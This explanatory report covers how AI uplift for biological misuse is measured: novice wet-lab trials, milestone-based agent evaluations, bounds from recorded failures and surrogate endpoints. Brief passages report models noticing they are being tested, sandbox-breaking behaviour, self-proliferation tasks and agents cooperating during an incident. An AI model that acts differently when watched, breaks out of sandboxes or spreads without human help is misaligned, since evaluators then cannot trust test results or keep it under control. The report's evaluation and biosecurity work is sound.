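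The point about safeguards is strong. A reasonable reply to the complaint about benign tasks is that these tests measure a knowledge barrier. An attacker who can't work out why an ordinary laboratory procedure failed will struggle with a dangerous one too. Anthropic defends its own tests similarly, arguing that a model can't help significantly with known weapons unless it can give the guidance a typical expert would. On this view, a model that does well removes one barrier, but the attacker still has to acquire materials and do the physical work.

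Anthropic tests its models under more generous conditions than an ordinary user has. It removes safeguards, adds search tools and refines its automated tests' prompts after studying failures. In the crop-disease exercise, it also supplied an expert in using the model. These conditions make sense for estimating the most that a model could contribute, though other critics could say that evaluators give participants too much help.

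The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 raise the opposite concern, that the model had too small a budget. In a test of biological sequence design, people had two to three hours, while the model had one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspect that a larger budget would have raised the model's score.

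Removing safeguards can also distort a test. Anthropic found that its unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed, and that it may judge its own plans even less well than the public version does. Models may also be increasingly likely to recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest models wrote that they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

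## What happened when novices did the laboratory work with harmless materials?

To learn whether a chatbot helps with laboratory work, not just written plans, evaluators have to put beginners in a laboratory and test what they produce. Few public studies have done this, and all those before 2026 were small or short.

### Ten people and some harmless bacteria

In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked their ten volunteers to make harmless bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein, a precursor of insulin. This is routine work for a biologist and takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a 2024 model, and the other five had only the internet. Everyone received ready-to-use materials and could try twice.

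| Result | Internet only (of 5) | ChatGPT and internet (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Made protein that the final test detected | 2 | 3 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but only by one or two people. If ChatGPT had no effect, the group using it would still do at least this much better on the first attempt about 26% of the time by chance.

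The daily checks mainly tested whether the bacteria had grown overnight. One person in each group passed every check but made no detectable protein. A study that stopped after the third day would have counted seven successes, two more than the final test found.

The pilot can't show how beginners would do alone, because a scientist helped anyone who got stuck. That help may have hidden some of the chatbot's benefit, since people without a chatbot got advice too. The researchers also concluded that the task was too easy. If most people succeed without AI, there is little room for AI to improve the result. They suggest making future tasks harder by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples.

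Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that, in studies like theirs, people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single test of statistical significance to mean much. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI. In early sessions, for example, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

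Observations like these can suggest safeguards that a significance test would not. For example, the researchers mention having models refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment, though this would also frustrate many students.

But watching ten people can't show how much a chatbot helps, and anyone deciding how strong the safeguards should be needs at least a rough figure. A study that records what a large number of people do can both estimate how much the chatbot helps and show where the help occurs. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves favour large trials that identify those moments, so that researchers can turn them into cheap tests for new models.

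### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 with Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, so many had studied biology but had little laboratory experience.

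The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging, so nobody could ask an expert. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from the inventory. They could try each task as often as they liked during the 39 four-hour sessions.

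The study had five tasks: diluting a dye accurately, keeping human cells growing, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers call the cell, DNA and virus tasks the core sequence because together they model building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was a harmless substitute that scientists use to carry genes into cells and that can't multiply by itself. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, this virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so producing it doesn't imply being able to produce a dangerous one.

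The researchers separated the tasks for safety. Participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task, so they could attempt it even if they had failed the DNA task. But they had to succeed at the cell task first.

The main measure was the share of people who succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

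The table shows the partial and final results. The paper doesn't report milestone rates for the dye task.

| Task | Milestone, AI | Milestone, control | Full success, AI | Full success, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute a dye | – | – | 82% | 78% |
| Grow human cells | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| Assemble DNA | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Produce a harmless virus | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| Measure RNA | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
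| All three core tasks | – | – | 5% | 7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone they had randomised.

### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

The AI group looks better if we count smaller steps. Hong and colleagues divided every task except the dye dilution into steps, from starting the task to succeeding at it. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of the DNA task. Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps and has the AI group ahead on 16, with the same exception.

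The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who finishes a task has also completed its earlier steps, and the same 153 people could attempt every task. A few capable people in one group could therefore put it ahead at many steps at once. If each step were a separate coin toss, the AI group would lead at 21 or more about once in 180,000 trials, but that calculation doesn't apply to linked steps.

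For a fairer test, the researchers recorded the furthest step each person reached in each task and estimated the probability that AI raised the odds of getting further. This probability was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is decent evidence that AI helped people make progress, but at the low end there is still nearly a one in five chance that it didn't, and these probabilities don't measure how large the help was.

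The analysis also assumes that AI changes the odds of getting further by the same factor throughout a task. So it can't represent a lead that disappears at the last step, as seems to have happened with the DNA.

The milestones did not reliably predict the final results. In the cell task, the AI group's lead grew from 11 percentage points at the milestone to 14 at the end. In the RNA task, 14 people with AI and seven without it passed the milestone, but only eight with AI and five without it fully succeeded. In the DNA task, the group that led at the milestone finished behind.

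In the virus task, ten people in each group passed the milestone, but 14 people with AI and nine without it succeeded fully, so at least four people in the AI group must have succeeded without passing the milestone. The milestone measured how many cells had taken up the DNA, while the final test measured how much virus the cells had made. The researchers had also lowered the pass mark for the final test to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could achieve. They did this after the trial but before learning who was in which group.

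This milestone evidently didn't mark a point on the way to success, as a milestone should. The list of 22 steps uses an easier version of it. With the original milestone, the AI group's success rate at that step would have been slightly lower than the other group's, because the AI group had one more member.

The AI group's lead in the final virus results came partly from the previous task. More of its members had succeeded with the cells, so 53 could attempt the virus, compared with 42 in the control group. If those 53 had succeeded at the control group's rate, about 11 would have produced the virus, which would account for roughly half of the gap between the control group's nine successes and the AI group's 14.

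### Did the help fade, or did too few people finish?

One explanation for the results is that AI helped people start and make progress, but the benefit didn't last to the end. The DNA task fits this explanation best, because the AI group led at the milestone but fell behind by the end. However, selection could produce the same pattern.

A simpler explanation is that four and five completions are too few to compare. If three more people with AI had finished, the AI group's completion rate would have been about 40% higher than the control group's. Active Site similarly says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

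If people had finished at the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, about 14 in the control group and 31 in the AI group would have done so. The DNA task caused much of the shortfall. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates on it of 58.5% without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%.

Because of this shortfall, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

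The second explanation therefore seems safer for the comparison between the groups. The trial doesn't show whether AI's early benefit lasted. Even in the DNA task, where the lead reversed, the final difference was just two people.

The eight-week trial may also have been too short to show a benefit. Half of the AI group had succeeded at the cell task by day 31, while the control group took until day 45 to reach that point. This left many people in both groups little time for the virus. In a longer trial, the AI group's head start might have led to more completions, or the control group might have caught up.

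After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks together. The model allows for differences in people's ability and uses data from all the tasks to estimate AI's effect on each one. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79.

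The better results on other tasks raise the estimate above 1. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different kinds of laboratory work. But if these models are especially weak at assembling DNA, using results from the cell task will make AI look more useful for the whole sequence than it was.

The trial is more informative about how rarely beginners with AI succeeded. Four of 77 people finished, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13% for the completion rate, far below the planned rate of 40.4%.

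Most forecasters were also too optimistic about the beginners. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results.

| Forecasters | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
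| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off. There were only 17 of them, so this is weak evidence about virologists in general, but it's a good reason not to replace a trial with expert opinion.

### What the trial left out

The trial's completion rates may be higher than a beginner starting with nothing would achieve, because the trial left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks together.

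Other features of the trial may make the rates too low. A determined attacker could spend more than 156 hours on the work, ask people for advice or use software built specially for biology. The researchers say their results shouldn't serve as a worst-case estimate.

Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, so someone who spent weeks on the cell task may never have seriously tried the DNA task. The RNA task opened only at the 23rd session, which left less time for it.

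In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says it isn't yet clear whether trials like this one underestimate or overestimate AI's effect in the real world. They could underestimate it if participants have too little practice with the models, or if others later build tools that make the models more useful.

### Why didn't the models help more?

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but some used them very little. About 40% never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have been more useful than a description. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't count pictures sent to Claude.

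People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success. But the estimate is too uncertain to show whether such a link exists, and people who were stuck may have asked more questions.

Participants in both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

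The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of tacit knowledge held beginners back. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how to judge whether cells look healthy or handle them without contaminating them. YouTube's popularity suggests that beginners needed to see the work done. But the AI group did best compared with the control group on the cell task, which depends heavily on such skills. The biggest problem was the DNA task, where participants needed correct information that a chatbot could have given them in writing.

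Wrong advice seems to explain much of this. Joe Torres, another senior author, said in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), supports this explanation. It was published with results from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In the DNA task, for example, they recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them. The analysis also found that models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often.

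If bad advice was the main obstacle, a repeat of the trial with newer models could have a very different result. If the main obstacle was handling cells or running out of time, better advice would help less. Checking a model's answers can't tell us which obstacle was the main one, because nobody has to act on them.

As of early November 2026, no published trial appears to have tested beginners using 2026 models in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* comes a little closer to such a trial than most written tests do. It describes 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpreting data is relevant to spotting what went wrong in an experiment, but no beginner has to carry out the correction.

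After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted a median of 7% for the AI group in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these predictions before the analysis of the newer models' advice came out. Parry and colleagues note that written test scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected, though the trial gives reason not to assume that laboratory success will rise with them.

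METR says the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti considers finding good staff a bigger obstacle to repeating it than the cost, and expects that later trials could be faster.

### Should evaluators test experts instead?

Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and are more likely to notice a bad answer, so a new model should be useful to them before it is useful to beginners. On this view, evaluators who wait for beginners to succeed will get their warning too late.

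Past attacks partly support the critics. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. A senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. People like these may need help with only one missing skill, which is much easier for a chatbot than teaching someone to work in a laboratory.

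The usual reply is that there are far more beginners than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the chance. That rate gives 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology. The beginners would pose the greater total risk unless each expert were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner.

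The gap can't be nearly that large in the trial's core sequence. About 6% of participants completed it, so even an expert who always succeeded would be only about 17 times as likely to complete it. But a real attack has many more steps than the trial, and an expert's advantage could grow with each one. The reply also depends on experts and beginners being equally likely to want to cause harm, and nobody knows whether they are.

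SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They warn against relying on people's inexperience for security. The trial modestly supports their argument, since five people completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. But most participants failed, even though they had the materials and equipment.

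Evaluators can test both beginners and experts. Tests with beginners can show whether AI is increasing the number of people who can do the work at all, and tests with experts may give an earlier warning about the people already closest to being dangerous. The most informative participants could be people between these groups, such as biologists trained in a different specialty.

Trials with experts will be harder to run. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do. One may have three years of experience and another twenty, so a small trial could easily put more of the veterans in one group.

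One solution is to compare each expert's work with and without AI, as some studies of written tasks have done with beginners. Half the experts would use AI on the first of two equally difficult tasks and the other half on the second, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

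## How can separate step results be combined into an estimate for the whole task?

An evaluator who tests the steps of a task separately gets a success rate for each step and has to combine them into one for the whole task. Multiplying the rates works under some conditions, but when those conditions don't hold, the product can be too low by a factor of a hundred or more.

### The milestone method

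In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind multiplied the results of separate steps when testing AI agents on long computer tasks. The tasks involved skills that might help an AI system spread or gain resources without human help, such as setting up an email account, installing another model or creating a Bitcoin wallet. By default, Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, an open-source version of ten of the tasks, requires a person to approve every action because the agents have open access to the web.

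Complete successes were rare, so the researchers divided each task into milestones that the agent had to pass in order, and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each one. The share of runs that succeed is an estimate of the chance of passing that step after passing the ones before it. In the simplest version of the method, the evaluator then multiplies these estimates:

P(finish) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, after step 1) × … × P(step k, after steps 1 to k − 1)

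Here k is the number of steps. The formula extends the two-factor identity for a single stopping point to any number of them.

The town council could use this method for its fountain. Suppose 80% of volunteers write a workable plan, and 75% of those given a workable plan order the right parts. Half of those given the parts build a working dispenser, and 40% of those given a dispenser make it go off on time in the bathtub. The estimated chance of completing all four steps is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%.

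Multiplying the steps' success rates can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a task has two steps and each succeeds 10% of the time, the whole task succeeds 1% of the time. In 100 runs of the whole task, an evaluator would see no successes about 37% of the time. In 100 runs of each step, she would see about ten successes per step, and the standard error of her estimate for the whole task would fall from 1 percentage point to about 0.4. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that the product never has a higher variance than the direct estimate. The proof assumes that every step is necessary and that the evaluator runs each one as many times as she would have run the whole task.

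But multiplying the steps' success rates compounds their errors. If starting from prepared states inflates the success rate on each of four steps by 10% of its true value, the product is 46% too high.

When an agent failed all ten runs at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much expert help it needed. The evaluator samples several possible next actions from the model and lists them from most to least probable. An expert then picks the first one that would make progress. Picking action number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The first action on the list counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6. A low total should mean that the agent is close to succeeding without help.

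The evaluator can also convert a total in bits into a probability by starting at 1 and halving once for each bit. This is equivalent to multiplying together one factor for each action. An action at position i on the list contributes a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position and 1/6 for the second.

### What happens after a failure

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the chance of completing the task in one attempt, without failing any step. With four steps at 50% each, that is 6.25%. But most attackers can try again, and their chance of finishing depends on how much progress they keep after a failure.

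Suppose an agent has 12 attempts to complete a four-step task, where each attempt covers one step and has a 50% chance of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to finish, which happens in 1,224 of the 4,096 possible sequences of successes and failures (about 30%). If it keeps all its progress, it needs any four successes, which happens in 3,797 of the sequences (about 93%). If it saves its progress only after the second step, the probability of finishing is between these two.

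| After a failure, the agent goes back to | Chance of finishing within 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| The start | 30% |
| The start or the halfway checkpoint, whichever it reached last | 62% |
| The step it has just failed | 93% |

The step rates are the same in all three rows, so an evaluator can't tell from milestone tests alone which row applies. She has to work it out from the task, and many tasks are mixed, with a failure undoing some progress but not all of it. A prankster who floods his dispenser has to buy a new pump, but he still has his plan. If a company's security staff lock an agent out of a network, it may have to break in again, but it may still have the passwords it found.

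### From a record of failures to a limit on risk

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much this matters when success is rare. A "clean sheet" is a set of milestone tests in which every run failed. Let k be the number of steps, B the total number of step attempts an agent can make, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is the same at every step. The chance of finishing is then approximately:

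- Bp^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start (full reset)
- (Bp)^k / k! if the agent keeps all its progress (full retention)

The symbol k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, which is 24 for four steps. Both approximations require a large B and a small p. The first also requires Bp^k to be small, and the second requires Bp to be small, so neither works for the 50% example.

Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. That run could begin at about B points, with probability p^k at each. Under full retention, the successes can be spread out, and there are about B^k / k! ways to choose which k attempts succeed.

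With four steps, a 0.1% success rate on each step and 100 attempts, the chance of finishing is about one in 10 billion under full reset and four in a million under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under full reset but multiplies it by 16 under full retention.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their model to a result from Phuong and colleagues. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, both now long out of date, had each failed all ten runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues had calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance that a single complete trial would succeed, but had made no claim about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many step attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

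If all four steps had a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of forty failures out of forty would be about 2.5% (0.912^40 ≈ 0.025). So 8.8% is the highest rate the four steps could share without that chance falling below 2.5%. One step could have a higher rate if the others had lower ones, but the product of the four is largest when they are equal. At 8.8%, the chance of four successes in a row is about 0.006%. Under full reset, a run of four could begin at any of the first B − 3 of B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. Using the unrounded rate, this upper bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

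That bound is slightly too cautious, and a computer-assisted proof extends it to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures cover only 10 attempts. Since an agent needs four attempts to finish even if it never fails, it can fail at most six times and still finish within 10.

Extra testing helps much more under full reset than under full retention. The table uses the simpler bound for full reset and an exact calculation for full retention, with the same 1% limit and 97.5% confidence.

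| Failures recorded at each of four milestones | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest plausible success rate. Under full reset, this makes a run of four successes about 16 times less likely, so the agent can have many more attempts before the risk reaches 1%. Under full retention, the number of attempts it can have before reaching that risk only about doubles.

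The difference can make testing impractical for large campaigns. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task, an evaluator needs about 1,200 recorded failures under full reset but 16 million under full retention.

When a task has checkpoints, the evaluator should concentrate testing on the longest stretches that an agent must complete without a failure. Suppose a task has a stretch of three steps, then a checkpoint and one final step, and that each attempt at a step succeeds 1% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the agent would have only about a 1% chance of completing the first three steps in a row, but it would almost certainly complete the final step if it got there. Tests of the final step would therefore barely improve the estimate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as success rates fall and budgets grow, the most efficient plan in such cases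 divides nearly all the tests equally among the steps in the longer stretches.

### When nobody can test the last step

The forty failures covered every step of the task, but in a truncated evaluation the last step may be too dangerous to test, even from a prepared state. The evaluator can still get an upper limit by assuming that anyone who reaches that step will succeed at it.

This assumption can change the estimate a lot. Without the ten failures at the fourth milestone, if the evaluator treated that step as certain, the same formula would give 9 attempts instead of 169 under full reset, and 5 instead of 10 under full retention.

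If the last step is easy, as when a prankster with a working dispenser only has to carry it to the fountain, assuming it always succeeds makes the estimate only slightly less accurate. If the last step is hard, evaluators can test a harmless substitute to account for the failures that this assumption would leave out, but only if the substitute is no harder than the real step.

### How milestone estimates compare with full runs

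All these calculations assume that nobody can skip a step or take another route, as the prankster with food colouring at home can.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method by comparing its estimates with complete runs on ten harmless tasks, mostly involving arithmetic, logic puzzles or short programs. They used GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer had to be right.

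The milestone estimates matched the strict grades well. The success rate under strict grading fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. That mismatch could be chance, because the agent succeeded only once in 100 runs. Under outcome grading, the success rate was above the interval on seven tasks. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Right final answer | Every milestone right, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
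|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Solve a trail of puzzles in folders | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Fix a program and use its output | 40% | 30% | 36% | 5% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In a third of the runs on the freon task, the agent reached the right answer without submitting every intermediate value correctly. An agent may use a different method, do the steps in another order, or solve a step without reporting it properly.

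Two of the seven misses were smaller than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. But the milestone estimate was lower than the outcome rate on all ten tasks, averaging 44% compared with 58%. The researchers had also chosen tasks whose steps depended on each other, which should have suited the method. They expect a larger error on tasks such as debugging a big program, where an agent could fix the faults in many orders.

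For a dangerous task, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high because it makes the agent look safer than it is. An evaluator who knows about the other routes can estimate the chance of success on each route and add these up to get an upper limit on the overall chance of success. This limit doesn't account for routes that nobody has thought of.

The expert-help estimates were much worse and bore little relation to the real success rates. Doubling a number, the easiest task in the table, got a lower estimate than the hardest task. The doubling task has eight milestones, and if the expert accepts the first action on the list eight times, the estimate is 1/2^8, or 0.4%, even though the agent almost never fails. Højmark and colleagues made only three guided runs of each task and left out any that failed. Leaving out the failures should have raised the estimates, so it can't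 explain why they were so low.

They trace the problem to the penalty for each action. If almost any action on the list would work, the factor should be close to 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2. An evaluator could therefore make an easy task look as difficult as a hard one by adding trivial steps, such as printing a word on the screen. The score may still be useful for comparing two models on the same task, since the penalty for trivial steps would apply to both.

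Inspect Evals has since removed the expert-guided version of the DeepMind tests because it was broken. The fault seems to have been in the software, so the removal doesn't show whether anyone has fixed the formula.

### Do prepared states resemble real ones?

Even with only one route, a milestone estimate is right only if agents do about as well from the prepared states as from the states they would reach themselves. This is part of the transport assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that milestone tests don't check it.

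Phuong and colleagues started their agents from solutions written by people. Højmark and colleagues instead used the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone, which should be more realistic. But on the task of modifying a program twice, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and the programs they produced were poor. Starting the second step from these programs gave an estimated success rate of 0.1% for the whole task, while starting from a human-written program gave 4.3%. The choice of starting point therefore changed the estimate by a factor of about 40, and with only one strict success in 100 full runs, it's hard to say which estimate was closer to the truth.

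A single prepared state may also represent only a few of the ways a task can go. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of AI agents fixing software. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences led to different strategies later. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted for each task. An evaluator should therefore use several starting points for each milestone and check how much the result depends on them.

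Another problem with human-written solutions is that future models may learn them from the internet, so Inspect Evals keeps the solutions to its milestones in an encrypted file.

### Hidden causes that link the steps

Multiplying also gives a wrong estimate when something the evaluator can't see affects several steps at once. In a two-step example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden factor is favourable with probability r at the start of each campaign. Every attempt in the campaign succeeds if the factor is favourable and fails if it isn't.

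An agent that passes the first step must have a favourable factor, so it is certain to pass the second. Its chance of completing both steps is therefore r, the same as its chance of passing each step alone. An evaluator who tests each step in fresh campaigns and multiplies the two success rates gets r² instead. If r is 20%, her estimate is 4%. With four such steps, the true chance would still be 20%, but her estimate would be 0.16%, which is 125 times too low.

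A model might behave a little like this if it decides early in a conversation whether a request is legitimate, then helps with everything or refuses everything. In studies with people, the hidden factor could be patience or skill. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows signs of such a factor. If success at the DNA task had been unrelated to success at the virus task, about four of the 153 participants would be expected to complete both, but nine did.

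If a hidden factor like this is possible, the chance of completing all four steps in one pass could be as high as 8.8%, the same as for a single step, instead of 0.006%. That is above the 1% target, so the record of forty failures wouldn't be enough to approve even one uninterrupted pass. The evaluator would have learned just as much from forty failed runs of the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite software reliability research that reaches the same conclusion, that separate tests have no advantage when the parts can depend on each other in any way.

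If the evaluator assumes nothing about how the steps are linked, the highest possible chance of completing the whole task in one pass is the success rate of the hardest step. In the council's example this limit is 40%, while multiplying the steps' success rates gives 12%.

To rule out such links, the model in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* requires that an agent's chance of passing a step never exceed the pass rate in the tests, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its mistakes can break this rule, because its tenth attempt may be much better than its first. Agents that help each other, as they did in OpenAI's July incident, can also break it, because when one agent fails, the others may keep what they have learned.

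### Estimates that don't need prepared states

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods that physicists and engineers use to study rare events. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply one of these methods, weighted ensemble sampling, to harmful text. They note that measuring an event with a probability of about one in 100,000 may take a million ordinary responses.

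Their method might start 100 responses to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/100. After the model has written part of each one, the method groups the responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. If only one response is in a promising group, the method might make four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/400, and let the model continue each copy separately. It drops some responses from crowded groups and gives their weight to the ones that remain. It repeats this several times, then adds up the weights of the finished responses in which the event happened.

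The method keeps each group's total weight the same when it copies or drops responses, so the estimate is right on average no matter how the responses are grouped. Poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier.

This would avoid several problems with milestones. Every continuation starts from something the model itself produced, and the model doesn't have to pass fixed steps in a fixed order. If a model decides early to cooperate, the copies inherit that decision, which preserves the link between early and late steps.

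But Liu and colleagues tested the method on single responses, not on agents carrying out long tasks. They also group responses using the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often can't see. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this area of research as still at a very early stage.

For an agent, the evaluator would have to copy both its text and the computer it was working on. That is feasible in a simulated network but not on the live internet, where other people's systems would also have to return to their earlier state. Evaluators cannot copy a beginner halfway through a laboratory task, so studies with people have to start participants from prepared states or follow each one from the first step to the last.

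## When does early progress predict success at the end?

When a study follows people or agents through a whole task, evaluators can check whether the halfway results predicted the final ones. If they did, a later study might stop halfway and still support a claim about the whole task. Medical researchers have worked for decades on predicting final outcomes from early results, because they often can't wait to see how long patients live.

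### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measure that stands in for a later outcome. For example, a cancer trial might record whether tumours shrink and treat that as evidence about survival. The town council's surrogate for green fountains is the number of completed orders at the mock shop.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates: the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision-making*). Once you know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment she had shouldn't help you predict her outcome.

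For the fountain, this means that volunteers who complete an order must be equally likely to finish the prank with or without the chatbot. That is hard to achieve, because if the chatbot helps weaker volunteers complete an order, a smaller share of the people who order in its group will finish. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic.

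The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which published its main results in 1991, shows that a treatment can improve a plausible surrogate measure and still make the final outcome worse. Heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die than those with few, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial took patients whose extra beats had fallen sharply on one of these drugs, then randomly gave them that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 8.3% of the patients on encainide or flecainide had died (63 of 755), more than double the 3.5% on placebo (26 of 743).

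Extra heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs could also set off fatal heart rhythms. Weir and Taylor list this kind of side effect as one reason that surrogates fail. A surrogate may also accompany the disease without causing any of the harm, or the disease may do most of its harm in ways that don't involve the surrogate. A chatbot could make the council's surrogate misleading in a similar way to the heart drugs, by helping people complete their orders while persuading them to buy a pump that doesn't work.

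CAST also shows why a link between individual patients' early and final results isn't enough. Patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer, but the drugs that reduced extra beats killed some patients. Similarly, volunteers who write good orders may build better dispensers because they are careful, and a chatbot that improves everyone's orders won't make anyone more careful. Weir and Taylor quote NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's health service, as advising researchers to compare effects on the surrogate and the outcome across several trials.

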